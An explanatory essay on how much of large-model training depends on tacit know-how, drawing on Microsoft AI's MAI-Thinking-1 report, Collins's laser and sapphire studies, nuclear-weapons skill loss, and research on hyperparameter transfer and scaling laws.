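# Tacit knowledge and unwritten know-how in large-scale model training

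## What goes into training a large model, and what is tacit knowledge?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They run it over an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve, and then train it further to solve problems, use software tools and refuse dangerous requests. A training run is one continuous stretch of this process. Much of the method is public, in papers and free code, but the people who carry it out also depend on know-how, the practical skill of getting a run to work. Some of that skill is written down, and some may be tacit, which means that people can use it but have not put it into words, and perhaps cannot.

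### One model from start to finish

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the company built the model of that name, from the first design choices to the safety tests. The company rates the model as competitive with Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's mid-range models. That puts it a little behind the frontier of 2026, but most developers of large models go through the same stages.

Training a large model starts with an architecture, the layout of the model's calculations. MAI-Thinking-1, for example, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in 78 layers. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. It uses only about 35 billion parameters for any one token, because half the layers contain 512 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token.

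Engineers test such choices through ablations, in which they change one thing, hold the rest fixed and measure the difference. Microsoft AI ran its ablations on a "ladder" of models of the same design, the smallest with 365 million active parameters, and expressed each result as an efficiency gain. A gain of 1.3 means that the old design would need 30% more computation to match the new one. The result can depend on whether the team counts arithmetic operations or training time. One variant with experts in every layer scored 1.03 on operations, a slight improvement, but 0.82 on training time on the team's own machines. The team kept the alternating layout.

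Meanwhile, others prepare the data. The team collected web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code, removed duplicates and tried to remove AI-written text, then decided how much of each kind of data to use. Code made up 55% of the final mixture. Training made about five passes over the 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics but used only about half of the available general web text.

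Pretraining, the first and largest pass over the data, covered 30 trillion tokens on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The model takes in a batch of text, here 134 million tokens, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really did come next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to giving the right token about one chance in seven, and a loss of 1 to better than one in three. Software then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter showing how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a small step downhill:

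new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The update rule actually used, AdamW, also smooths the gradient over recent batches and rescales it for each parameter. At 134 million tokens a step, the whole run takes about 224,000 steps.

The learning rate sets the size of the step. If it is too large, the model overshoots and the loss can rise uncontrollably, and if it is too small, training wastes computing time. Microsoft AI raised it over the first 12 billion tokens to a peak of 0.0002, then gradually lowered it to a tenth of that. Lowering it to a hundredth of the peak is more common, but the team had found that stopping at a tenth made the model do better after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The pretraining loss alone would not have shown this benefit.

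During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and everything else it needs to resume. Chips and cables fail often at this scale, and after a failure the run goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps.

Two shorter stages of mid-training followed, on 3.55 trillion tokens with a larger share of science and mathematics. They also increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 16,000 tokens to about 262,000. The next step was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For each problem, Microsoft AI sampled 128 answers and compared each with the group's average. It dropped problems that the model solved less than a tenth or more than four-fifths of the time, because near-identical scores leave little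 to compare. The team trained three specialist models this way, one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on their outputs and finished with another short round of RL.

Evaluation runs alongside all of this. During pretraining, the team measured loss on nearly 40 private sets of text and combined the results into one score, in which coding counts for half and general knowledge for a tenth. People chose these weights, which Microsoft AI describes as a way to codify decisions about priorities. The finished model was then evaluated on public benchmarks, in side-by-side comparisons by human judges, and by testers who tried to make it misbehave.

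### Why nobody rehearses the largest run

A full-scale rehearsal would cost as much as the run itself, and if it went well the team would keep the resulting model. Microsoft AI named its training software YOLO, for You Only Launch Once. The company lost 51 hours of its pretraining run, a tenth of the total, to failures, slowdowns and restarts. That implies the run took about 510 hours, or three weeks, and used about 4.2 million chip-hours.

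Nathan Lambert, who worked on model training at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that a laboratory gets only a few big pretraining runs a year, and every improvement has to be included in one of them. A person who spends three years on pretraining may therefore have only perhaps ten such runs to learn from.

Teams experiment on small models and extrapolate. This usually works, but some behaviour appears only at scale. For an earlier generation of its models, Microsoft AI compared two data mixtures, one heavy in science and mathematics and the other about half code. In smaller models, the science-heavy mixture gave the lower loss on science text, as expected. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy mixture was still ahead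 a quarter of the way through, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it around the middle of the run and finished with the lower loss on science text.

The team's best guess at the cause was two sources with good scientific content but a lot of near-repetition. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. A small model still had plenty to learn from them, but a large model ran out of new things to learn.

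Results like this are why judgment matters. Small experiments narrow the options, but someone who has seen few large runs still has to decide which results to believe. At least part of that judgment can be turned into a routine procedure. After the reversal, Microsoft AI changed its procedure to check how each candidate mixture improved with scale, and in the next round the best candidate stayed the same as the models grew.

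### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made this kind of knowledge a subject of study. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". The better-known version, "we can know more than we can tell", is from his later book *The Tacit Dimension*, as quoted in the essay *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*.

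Polanyi's everyday example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even ride well while holding a mistaken theory of how she does it. On Polanyi's account, she relies on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and she would wobble if she turned her full attention to the movements.

Polanyi accepted that such knowledge might eventually be put into words. Motion studies can pick out some of the movements in a skill, he agreed, and someone might work out how cyclists stay upright. But he argued that people could ride before anyone had worked this out, and that even good instructions leave a gap the learner has to close by her own effort. Medical students, he wrote, learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks, but this knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

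Reading a loss curve is a comparable skill in model training. Early in the pretraining of MAI-Thinking-1, the loss jumped several times. Such a spike may pass or ruin the run, and someone has to decide whether to stop while thousands of chips are running. Microsoft AI let the run continue, and each time the loss soon recovered. An engineer who has watched many such curves may feel sure that a spike will pass without being able to say what about its shape makes her sure. Here too, some of the basis for the judgment can be made explicit. Using its logs, the team linked the spikes to moments when the router sent far too many tokens to a few experts, which software can measure.

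Secret knowledge is different from tacit knowledge. Microsoft AI withholds the full list of its datasets, partly for competitive reasons, and a single leaked file would reveal that list but not any tacit knowledge.

### How teams pass the know-how on

Lambert's account of Tülu 3 illustrates how much practice goes into a model even when somebody else has done the pretraining. In this project, which ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024, Ai2 took Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta had pretrained, and gave it the later stages of training. The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, hundreds of them from its own experimental runs. Around 80% of the experiments used the model with 8 billion parameters, where a run took less than a day, and 19% used the one with 70 billion, where a run took two or three days. Only a handful used the largest, with 405 billion. Unlike a pretraining team, the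 team could try something, see it fail and try again within a week. Lambert also reports that results at this stage carry over to larger models extremely well.

Tülu 3 has more than 20 authors. Lambert estimates that two to four focused engineers could now apply the same approach, and that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. This is one practitioner's estimate, and it covers only the cheaper part of training. If it is roughly right, much of what the team worked hard to learn is in the written recipe, not just in their heads.

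Still, his advice to managers assumes that much knowledge stays with people. He recommends small core teams, in one room where possible, because best practice changes so fast. He warns against letting information become concentrated in individuals, though he grants that this is partly inevitable "with the best employees holding so much know how". He also describes managing "yolo runs" well as a coveted and closely held skill. In these runs, a team bets on several changes at once without having tested each one separately.

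The closest thing to a classical apprenticeship is regular criticism from someone more experienced. Eric Steinberger, who later founded the AI company Magic, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI* that as a teenager he asked a DeepMind researcher to spend a year "bashing" his work every two weeks, as a sort of accelerated doctorate. Inside companies the arrangement is often looser. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours where researchers could bring a broken experiment to the people who knew the systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance fell during 2026, that one team has stopped holding them, and that traffic in a main internal help channel also fell. Colleagues credit coding agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and tools, and find them very good at troubleshooting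 the company's research infrastructure. The evidence is partly anecdotal and concerns repairs more than research judgment; OpenAI adds that people still decide which ideas and results to pursue. But it suggests that a system able to read and run the code could provide some of what researchers used to get from a colleague.

Teams also leave records. The Tülu 3 group stored its models' scores with notes on how it had made each model, so that it could plot the whole project in order. Microsoft AI gave every type of failure in its cluster an owner, a warning signal and a figure for the computing time lost to it. Such reviews matter because, as Georgescu and Narayanamurti point out in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, published articles almost never describe dead ends. In their account, people pass on what did not work through conversation, and some of that knowledge is lost when a researcher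 leaves or a technician retires. They distinguish between things that nobody bothered to write down and things that are hard to put into writing, and better record-keeping helps only with the first kind. The boundary between the two is not settled.

### Why forecasters care

Some forecasts of AI progress depend on whether AI systems can acquire this know-how. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and the feedback loop that some researchers expect to follow, in which each generation of systems builds a better one. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from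 AI. A system that did this research would need the know-how. If it can learn it only as an apprentice does, through a few expensive runs alongside people who already have it, then automating AI research may require general learning ability, meaning the capacity to pick up a new skill in an unfamiliar domain from few examples and little practice, almost as a person does. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to absorb new facts and skills on the fly among the likely prerequisites for a high degree of automation, and notes that a system that learned new tasks from little data could soon have large effects far outside AI companies. But logs, code and cheap small-scale practice may be enough, in which case a much narrower system might do. That depends on how much of the know-how is tacit, and on whether an AI system could acquire that part without being a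 general learner.

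## What have sociologists learned about knowledge that written instructions fail to carry?

For more than fifty years, sociologists have watched scientists try to copy one another's equipment and experiments. The two best-known studies come from physics. In both, everyone agreed on what counted as success, so a failed copy pointed to something missing from the instructions.

### A laser nobody could build from the papers

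In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. Such a laser needs an even electrical discharge through the gas, but at high pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

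*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the laser spread to Britain. In the summer of 1971, the British sociologist Harry Collins found seven laboratories there, two government laboratories and five university departments, that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique on.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that learned the technique did so through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the device, and both failed.

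Some of the difficulty was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always gives enough to show you have done it, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Competing groups answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered little, which kept secrets effectively because visitors rarely ask about details that seem unimportant.

Often the laser builders themselves did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to follow the equations could not do it. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

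Collins gave another example decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and run a wire, or lead, up to the top electrode. The laser would then fail, because a longer lead has more inductance, which slows the very sudden change in current that this laser depended on. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams do not show wire length, and people had not understood that it mattered.

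This was one small device in a new field, and Collins chose it partly because it suited his argument. He accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. No one had yet given detailed instructions a fair trial, either. Most of the early articles were brief and written to claim priority. An American laboratory set out to follow a later article that included scale drawings and part numbers, but it first phoned the authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins published before he knew how that attempt turned out.

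### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The sapphire case is closer to the problem of getting a good result rather than any result at all. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that goes on ringing for a long time when struck. The quality factor, or Q, measures this: it is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration, divided by the energy lost in each cycle. For a crystal vibrating at frequency f, the time the ringing takes to fall to half its amplitude is

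time to halve = Q × ln 2 / (π × f)

For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported quality factors (Q) of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. These small crystals vibrate roughly 40,000 times a second, so the amplitude of their ringing takes 37 minutes to halve at a Q of 400 million and under five minutes at 50 million.

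*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a Glasgow University group closed the gap. To make the measurement, the experimenter hangs a crystal in a loop of thread, pumps out the air, sets the crystal ringing and times the decay. Energy leaks into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and every leak lowers the result. In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. The group still could not get a high value. Checkhov left them a crystal, and they tried 20 suspensions over three weeks without getting past 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

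They carried on because by then they trusted Checkhov. In June 1999, after another week with him and a new crystal, they measured more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins uses the case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that people pass on when they work together but that papers often fail to convey. The simplest is concealed knowledge, which an experimenter withholds or a journal has no room to print. The Glasgow group pumped air out for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved that time in exploratory runs by accepting a poorer vacuum, the kind of detail that published reports tend to omit.

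Mismatched salience occurs when an expert and a learner attend to different things, so the expert does not think to mention something and the learner does not think to ask about it. The Glasgow group hung its crystals on threads as long as those planned for a real detector. Checkhov made his as short as he could, because a short thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. A diagram in the Russians' book did show a very short thread, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was schematic.

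Ostensive knowledge is knowledge that people have to convey by pointing, demonstrating or feeling. In one experiment, a thread needed grease where it touched a sapphire crystal. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow physicist could judge the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the sapphire, but could not describe the right amount in words.

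With unrecognised knowledge, an expert does something important without realising it, and a learner picks up the habit without either of them noticing. In an earlier version of the study, Collins (2000) gives the example of the varnish Stradivarius used on his violins and passed on to his apprentices. He writes that the varnish's importance had only just been recognised.

Uncognised knowledge lets people do things without knowing how they do them, such as forming correct sentences in their native language. Collins did not find any of it passing between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, since both had already absorbed the same general culture of physics.

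Much of what the Glasgow group learned can be written in a few lines: use a short thread, save the best vacuum for last, and keep adjusting the clamp. The group's leader said the main lesson was patience. Glasgow had been inclined to believe a value once several runs agreed, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days. Collins suggests that papers should report how hard a result was to get, so that a newcomer doesn't give up after, say, twenty runs. His invented example is a team that needed 17 months and about 165 runs the first time, and now needs about seven runs for each new sample.

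Collins attributes the twenty-year delay only partly to missing tacit knowledge. He also blames distrust and weak ties with Russian science. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently reproduced the Russian values with a tungsten wire, so personal contact was not the only way to obtain them.

### Which kinds could a machine acquire?

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to what stops people from making it explicit. He thought Polanyi had made tacit knowledge seem "more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling, 2010, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*).

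Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words if someone made the effort. It stays tacit because of how people relate to one another: they keep secrets, misjudge what others need to hear, or have not yet noticed what they are doing. The lead length and the short thread are both examples. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins calls this idea the key to separating the three kinds of tacit knowledge. A machine could in principle acquire relational knowledge if somebody wrote it down or if the machine discovered it by trial and error.

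Somatic tacit knowledge is know-how that depends on the human body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. People cannot balance by following a formula, because they cannot calculate and react fast enough. A machine with good sensors and motors can, so this limit applies only to human learners.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one person. To ride a bicycle in traffic, for example, a person needs to know not only how to balance but also what other road users expect, which differs from place to place and changes over time. Collins argued that people pick this up by living among others, and that nobody knew how to build a machine that could do the same. He argued this before the arrival of large language models, which learn from an enormous record of what people in a society have written.

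### Skill that fades without practice

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked in 1995 whether the world could in effect forget how to make nuclear weapons. Their study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with staff at the two American design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and on the histories of other countries' programmes.

The physicists who started the first nuclear weapons programme expected the bomb to be easy to design. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of its hardest problems had turned out to be practical engineering.

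By the 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said they still relied on judgment to know which results to trust. A newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried and failed to put this knowledge into a secret textbook, explaining that it was "too dynamic."

The evidence that such judgment can decay comes from a voluntary pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Former staff recalled that some experienced colleagues left and that the others came to trust their computer programs too much. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many weapons. But the staff were recalling these events some thirty years later, and many of the designers opposed a test ban, which gave them a reason to stress the value of testing. Lost skill is also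 hard to distinguish from missing data, because even an experienced designer might have misjudged the ageing without a test.

A longer pause in nuclear testing began in the 1990s. In 2005 the official in charge of the American stockpile told Slate (*When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*) that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus". The laboratories have since trained a new generation on supercomputer simulations and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, senior managers still say that the stockpile's reliability ultimately depends on expert judgment. Simulation has preserved some skill, but nobody can measure how much without nuclear tests.

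If written knowledge were enough to build the weapons, later programmes in other countries should have been much quicker than the first, especially those that set out to copy an existing design. MacKenzie gives the approximate dates below.

| Programme | Work began | First test | Years | Staff from an earlier programme? | Tried to copy a design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
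| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American device from a spy, but its leader said the team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain's scientists who had worked at Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory. They knew what the finished product should be like, but often not how to make its parts.

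These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Every programme also had to produce its own nuclear material, a huge industrial job, and some had far less money or urgency than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this, and they add that three of the four countries that later moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had. They also report that the first test in each of these countries seems to have worked, which counts against any strong claim for face-to-face teaching. The Soviet Union, France and China rebuilt the know-how with little or no help from anyone who had done it before, though they had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could be built, which the Americans had not known.

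### Tacit, or just not worth writing down?

Economists have a simpler explanation for much of this. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that much of the knowledge people call tacit could be written down, but nobody has done so because it would cost more than it was worth. Writing a good manual takes time from the people whose time is most valuable, and is worthwhile if many others will use it before it goes out of date. Five people in one room, working on something that changes every month, may be right not to write one. On this view, more tacit knowledge becomes worth codifying when writing gets cheaper or the audience grows.

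They also point out that an observer can mistake thoroughly learned written knowledge for tacit knowledge. Experts who learned from a textbook years ago no longer open it, so a visitor may conclude that their skill was never written down.

Some of the evidence from the physics laboratories fits this well. Collins defines tacit knowledge as what people cannot *or have not* set out in words, so his definition includes things that nobody bothered to write down. What he calls concealed knowledge is left out because of secrecy and page limits. Even the failed weapons textbook is ambiguous, because knowledge that is "too dynamic" to write down may be impossible to express, or it may change faster than anyone can revise the chapters.

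The economists have a harder time explaining why the length of the lead was left out. A sentence about it would have taken almost no effort to write and saved other laboratories a lot of work. It was missing because people did not know that the length mattered, so they could not have weighed the cost of including it. An economist could answer that somebody might have tested every feature of the laser one by one, and that this would have been too expensive. That is true, but if the cost of writing includes the cost of finding out, then almost any gap in human knowledge counts as a decision not to spend the money, and the theory no longer explains much.

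The grease is an intermediate case. The physicist who judged it by eye had no words for the right amount, but someone could perhaps have weighed it or photographed it under a microscope. None of these cases involves know-how that clearly could never be written down. In several, people could write it down only after someone had noticed it, usually because two groups were doing the same thing differently and one was failing.

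### When researchers try to write everything down

Recent reforms in psychology come close to a test of the economists' argument. After many well-known findings failed to hold up in the 2010s, reformers pressed researchers to publish their materials, data and procedures in full, and funders began to pay for exact repeats of famous studies. The benefits of writing things down had increased, and online storage had removed the page limit.

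In *Replication After Collins* (2025), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues followed 16 replication projects funded by a Dutch programme. They interviewed all 16 project leaders and about 20 other researchers, and watched six of the experiments in progress. Many of the researchers assumed at first that they would only have to follow the original procedure, doing everything "completely by the book", as one put it. But many had to ask the original authors for details. One researcher thought the original paper was well reported, yet said her team could not have repeated its analysis without talking to its authors. New protocols written with replication in mind also had gaps. In a project spread over several sites, one laboratory manager arranged a video call with the authors to go through the protocol.

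Researchers taught other skills by example or through practice. One research assistant had to act "strict and cold" to put volunteers under stress, and learned how by copying her supervisor. The supervisor also liked to have trainees go through the experiment as volunteers, so they would know how it felt. Another researcher, teaching an assistant to use an eye tracker, told her to practise on a roommate until she got a feeling for it.

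Better records clearly helped, and people could fill most of the remaining gaps with a conversation rather than a long stay in someone else's laboratory. But more writing also meant more to read. One researcher liked the idea of handing over everything, including photographs of the materials, but wondered who would ever work through it all.

Laser builders could tell when they had succeeded, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. The psychologists lacked such a clear sign. When a psychology experiment fails to reproduce an effect, either the team did it badly or the effect was never there, and the result alone does not show which. Model training is often more like the psychologists' case. A model that comes out somewhat worse than expected still runs and answers questions, and its engineers have to work out whether the idea was poor or they made a mistake in implementing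 it.

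## How do teams choose settings for a run they can afford only once?

Before a run starts, a team has to choose its hyperparameters, the settings that the model does not learn. The learning rate usually matters most. Others include the batch size and the weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. With a small model, the team can try twenty learning rates and keep the best. When a run is too expensive to repeat, the team tunes a small proxy model and carries the settings over to the large one. For a long time people did this by guesswork, with unreliable results. Since 2022, researchers have developed formulas for much of this process.

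### Why a wider model needs smaller steps

The width of a model is the number of values it carries for each token from one layer to the next. Each value in a hidden layer is a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, so in a model of width n the sum has n terms. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the size of the sum grows only with the square root of n. Engineers offset this growth by starting wider models with smaller weights.

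The changes made during training do not cancel in the same way. They tend to push the sum in one direction, so their combined effect grows with n itself. Adam, the optimizer of which AdamW is a variant, rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however wide the model is. If the incoming values have a typical size of 1, one step can change a hidden value by up to about

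change per step ≈ n × η

A rate that suits a narrow model can therefore make a wide one overshoot. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, worked out how each part of a network should change with width to keep the steps in proportion. They call the result maximal update parametrization, or muP. For hidden layers trained with Adam, the rule is

η at width n = η at base width × (base width / n)

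Suppose the best hidden-layer learning rate at width 256 is 0.008. A model of width 8,192 is 32 times wider, so its rate should be 0.008 / 32 = 0.00025. The product of width and learning rate is then about 2 in both models. Keeping 0.008 in the wider model would raise it to about 66.

Only some layers need the lower rate, and the rules for each layer fit in a short table. The input layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, does not sum over the width, so in this example it keeps its rate of 0.008. At 0.00025 it would hardly learn. The output layer needs both the lower rate and smaller starting weights.

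In one test on a simple image-recognition network, the best learning rate changed roughly tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192 under the usual setup, but stayed the same under muP. The largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yang and colleagues tuned the settings on a 40-million-parameter proxy and copied them to the full model. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining, and the resulting model outperformed the published model of the same size and roughly matched one twice as large.

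Some of the gain in that comparison may have come from other differences between the runs. The new model had diverged so often that the team trained it with more precise arithmetic than the original. The team also retrained the old version as a check, but discovered only afterwards that this run had used the wrong type of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens.

### Depth, batch size and training length

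The original paper warned that weight decay did not transfer, and that the best size for the starting weights did not carry over well to deeper models. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, found that with muP the best learning rate also moved as they added layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so more layers mean a larger total change. Their remedy, CompleteP, shrinks each contribution in proportion to the number of layers L:

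new total = old total + (1/L) × layer output

With this change, the best learning rate held steady from 2 layers to 128. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed about 12% less computation than muP when each method used its best shape, and 34% less at 179 layers. CompleteP also raises weight decay with width, by the same factor that it lowers the hidden-layer learning rate. AdamW multiplies the two, so each step still shrinks the weights by the same fraction.

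Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple added rules for batch size and training length in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025). The learning rate doubles when the batch size grows fourfold, and halves when the number of training tokens grows fourfold at the same batch size. They tuned a 50-million-parameter model and used its settings, with no further tuning, in a run with about 600 times as much computation.

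They also tried to follow the CompleteP recipe and found an error in its treatment of a minor AdamW setting in the input layer, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The error was enough to make their implementation fail a standard check on how the network's internal values change with size. The code released with the recipe also did not follow the paper's own advice about this constant. Dey and colleagues have since corrected the table and the code. As with Collins's laser builders, the mistake was found when another group tried to make the recipe work.

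The two groups still disagree on a larger point. Dey and colleagues found that dividing by the square root of L instead of L spoiled the transfer, but the Apple team found that either divisor worked.

How to adjust settings for depth and training length is also unsettled. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes depth as less well understood than width. It proposes scaling the learning rate as depth to the power −3/2, so a model four times as deep would need one-eighth the rate. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) still lists training length as a major challenge.

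### Rules fitted to thousands of runs

A team with enough chips can skip the theory and measure. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models in nearly a million GPU-hours and fitted two formulas, which they call the Step Law. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, they are

learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

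For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. The team had held back this case as a test, and trained 120 models on it with different settings. The formulas' choice came within 0.1% of the lowest loss, partly because loss changes little near the best settings.

In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) fitted a rule in which the best learning rate falls with the amount of training data, D, as D^−0.351. With ten times the data, this rule cuts the learning rate by more than half, while the Step Law doubles it.

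Batch size explains only part of the difference between the two teams' results. Zhou and colleagues kept the batch at 4 million tokens, whereas the Step Law also makes it 3.7 times larger, and a larger batch needs a higher learning rate. But under Apple's square-root rules, ten times the data with a batch 3.7 times larger should still lower the rate, to about 0.6 of its old value.

The schedules also differed. Zhou and colleagues held the rate constant after a short warm-up, a period at the start of training when the rate climbs from near zero. Li and colleagues lowered it gradually to 0.00001. They also tried ending at a tenth of the peak, as Microsoft AI did with MAI-Thinking-1, and found that this lowered the best peak rate. Someone who copies the formula without its schedule will get a rate that is somewhat too high.

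Fitted rules can still work better than rules derived from theory. Zhou and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, once with their own fitted rule and once with an extended version of muP. At both sizes, the model trained with the fitted rule did better on tests of general knowledge. They also found no benefit from giving different parts of the model their own learning rates. The Apple team, which tuned more settings for more parts, had found that separate settings made large-scale training 1.32 times faster.

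A team can also predict the loss with a trained neural network instead of a formula chosen in advance. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) describes a network that was trained on a mixed collection of training logs and takes a run's whole configuration as input. This approach uses the poor runs that a team would otherwise ignore.

### Predicting the loss of a model nobody has trained

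A team also has to decide how large the model should be and how much text to train it on. For this it uses a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from size, data or computation. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and then one named Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

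E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and a finite amount of text.

To fit the formula, a team trains many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and records the final losses. A program then searches for the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the measured loss. Hoffmann and colleagues used an error measure that squares small differences but grows only in proportion to large ones, which limits the influence of a few odd runs. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so they started it from 4,500 points and kept the best result.

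The formula also gives the best way to divide a computing budget. Training takes about C = 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest when αA / N^α equals βB / D^β, and it follows that the best model size grows as

N ∝ C^a, where a = β / (α + β)

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit. They did not have the losses, so they recovered them from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. The last two columns below show how much the model and the data should grow when the budget grows 1,000-fold.

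| Fit | E | A | B | α | β | a | Model size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.454 | 23× | 43× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.513 | 35× | 29× |

(The exponents in the first row give a = 0.457, not the published 0.454, but the growth is still about 23 times.) If a well-proportioned model starts at one billion parameters, one fit gives 23 billion for the larger budget, and the other gives about 35 billion.

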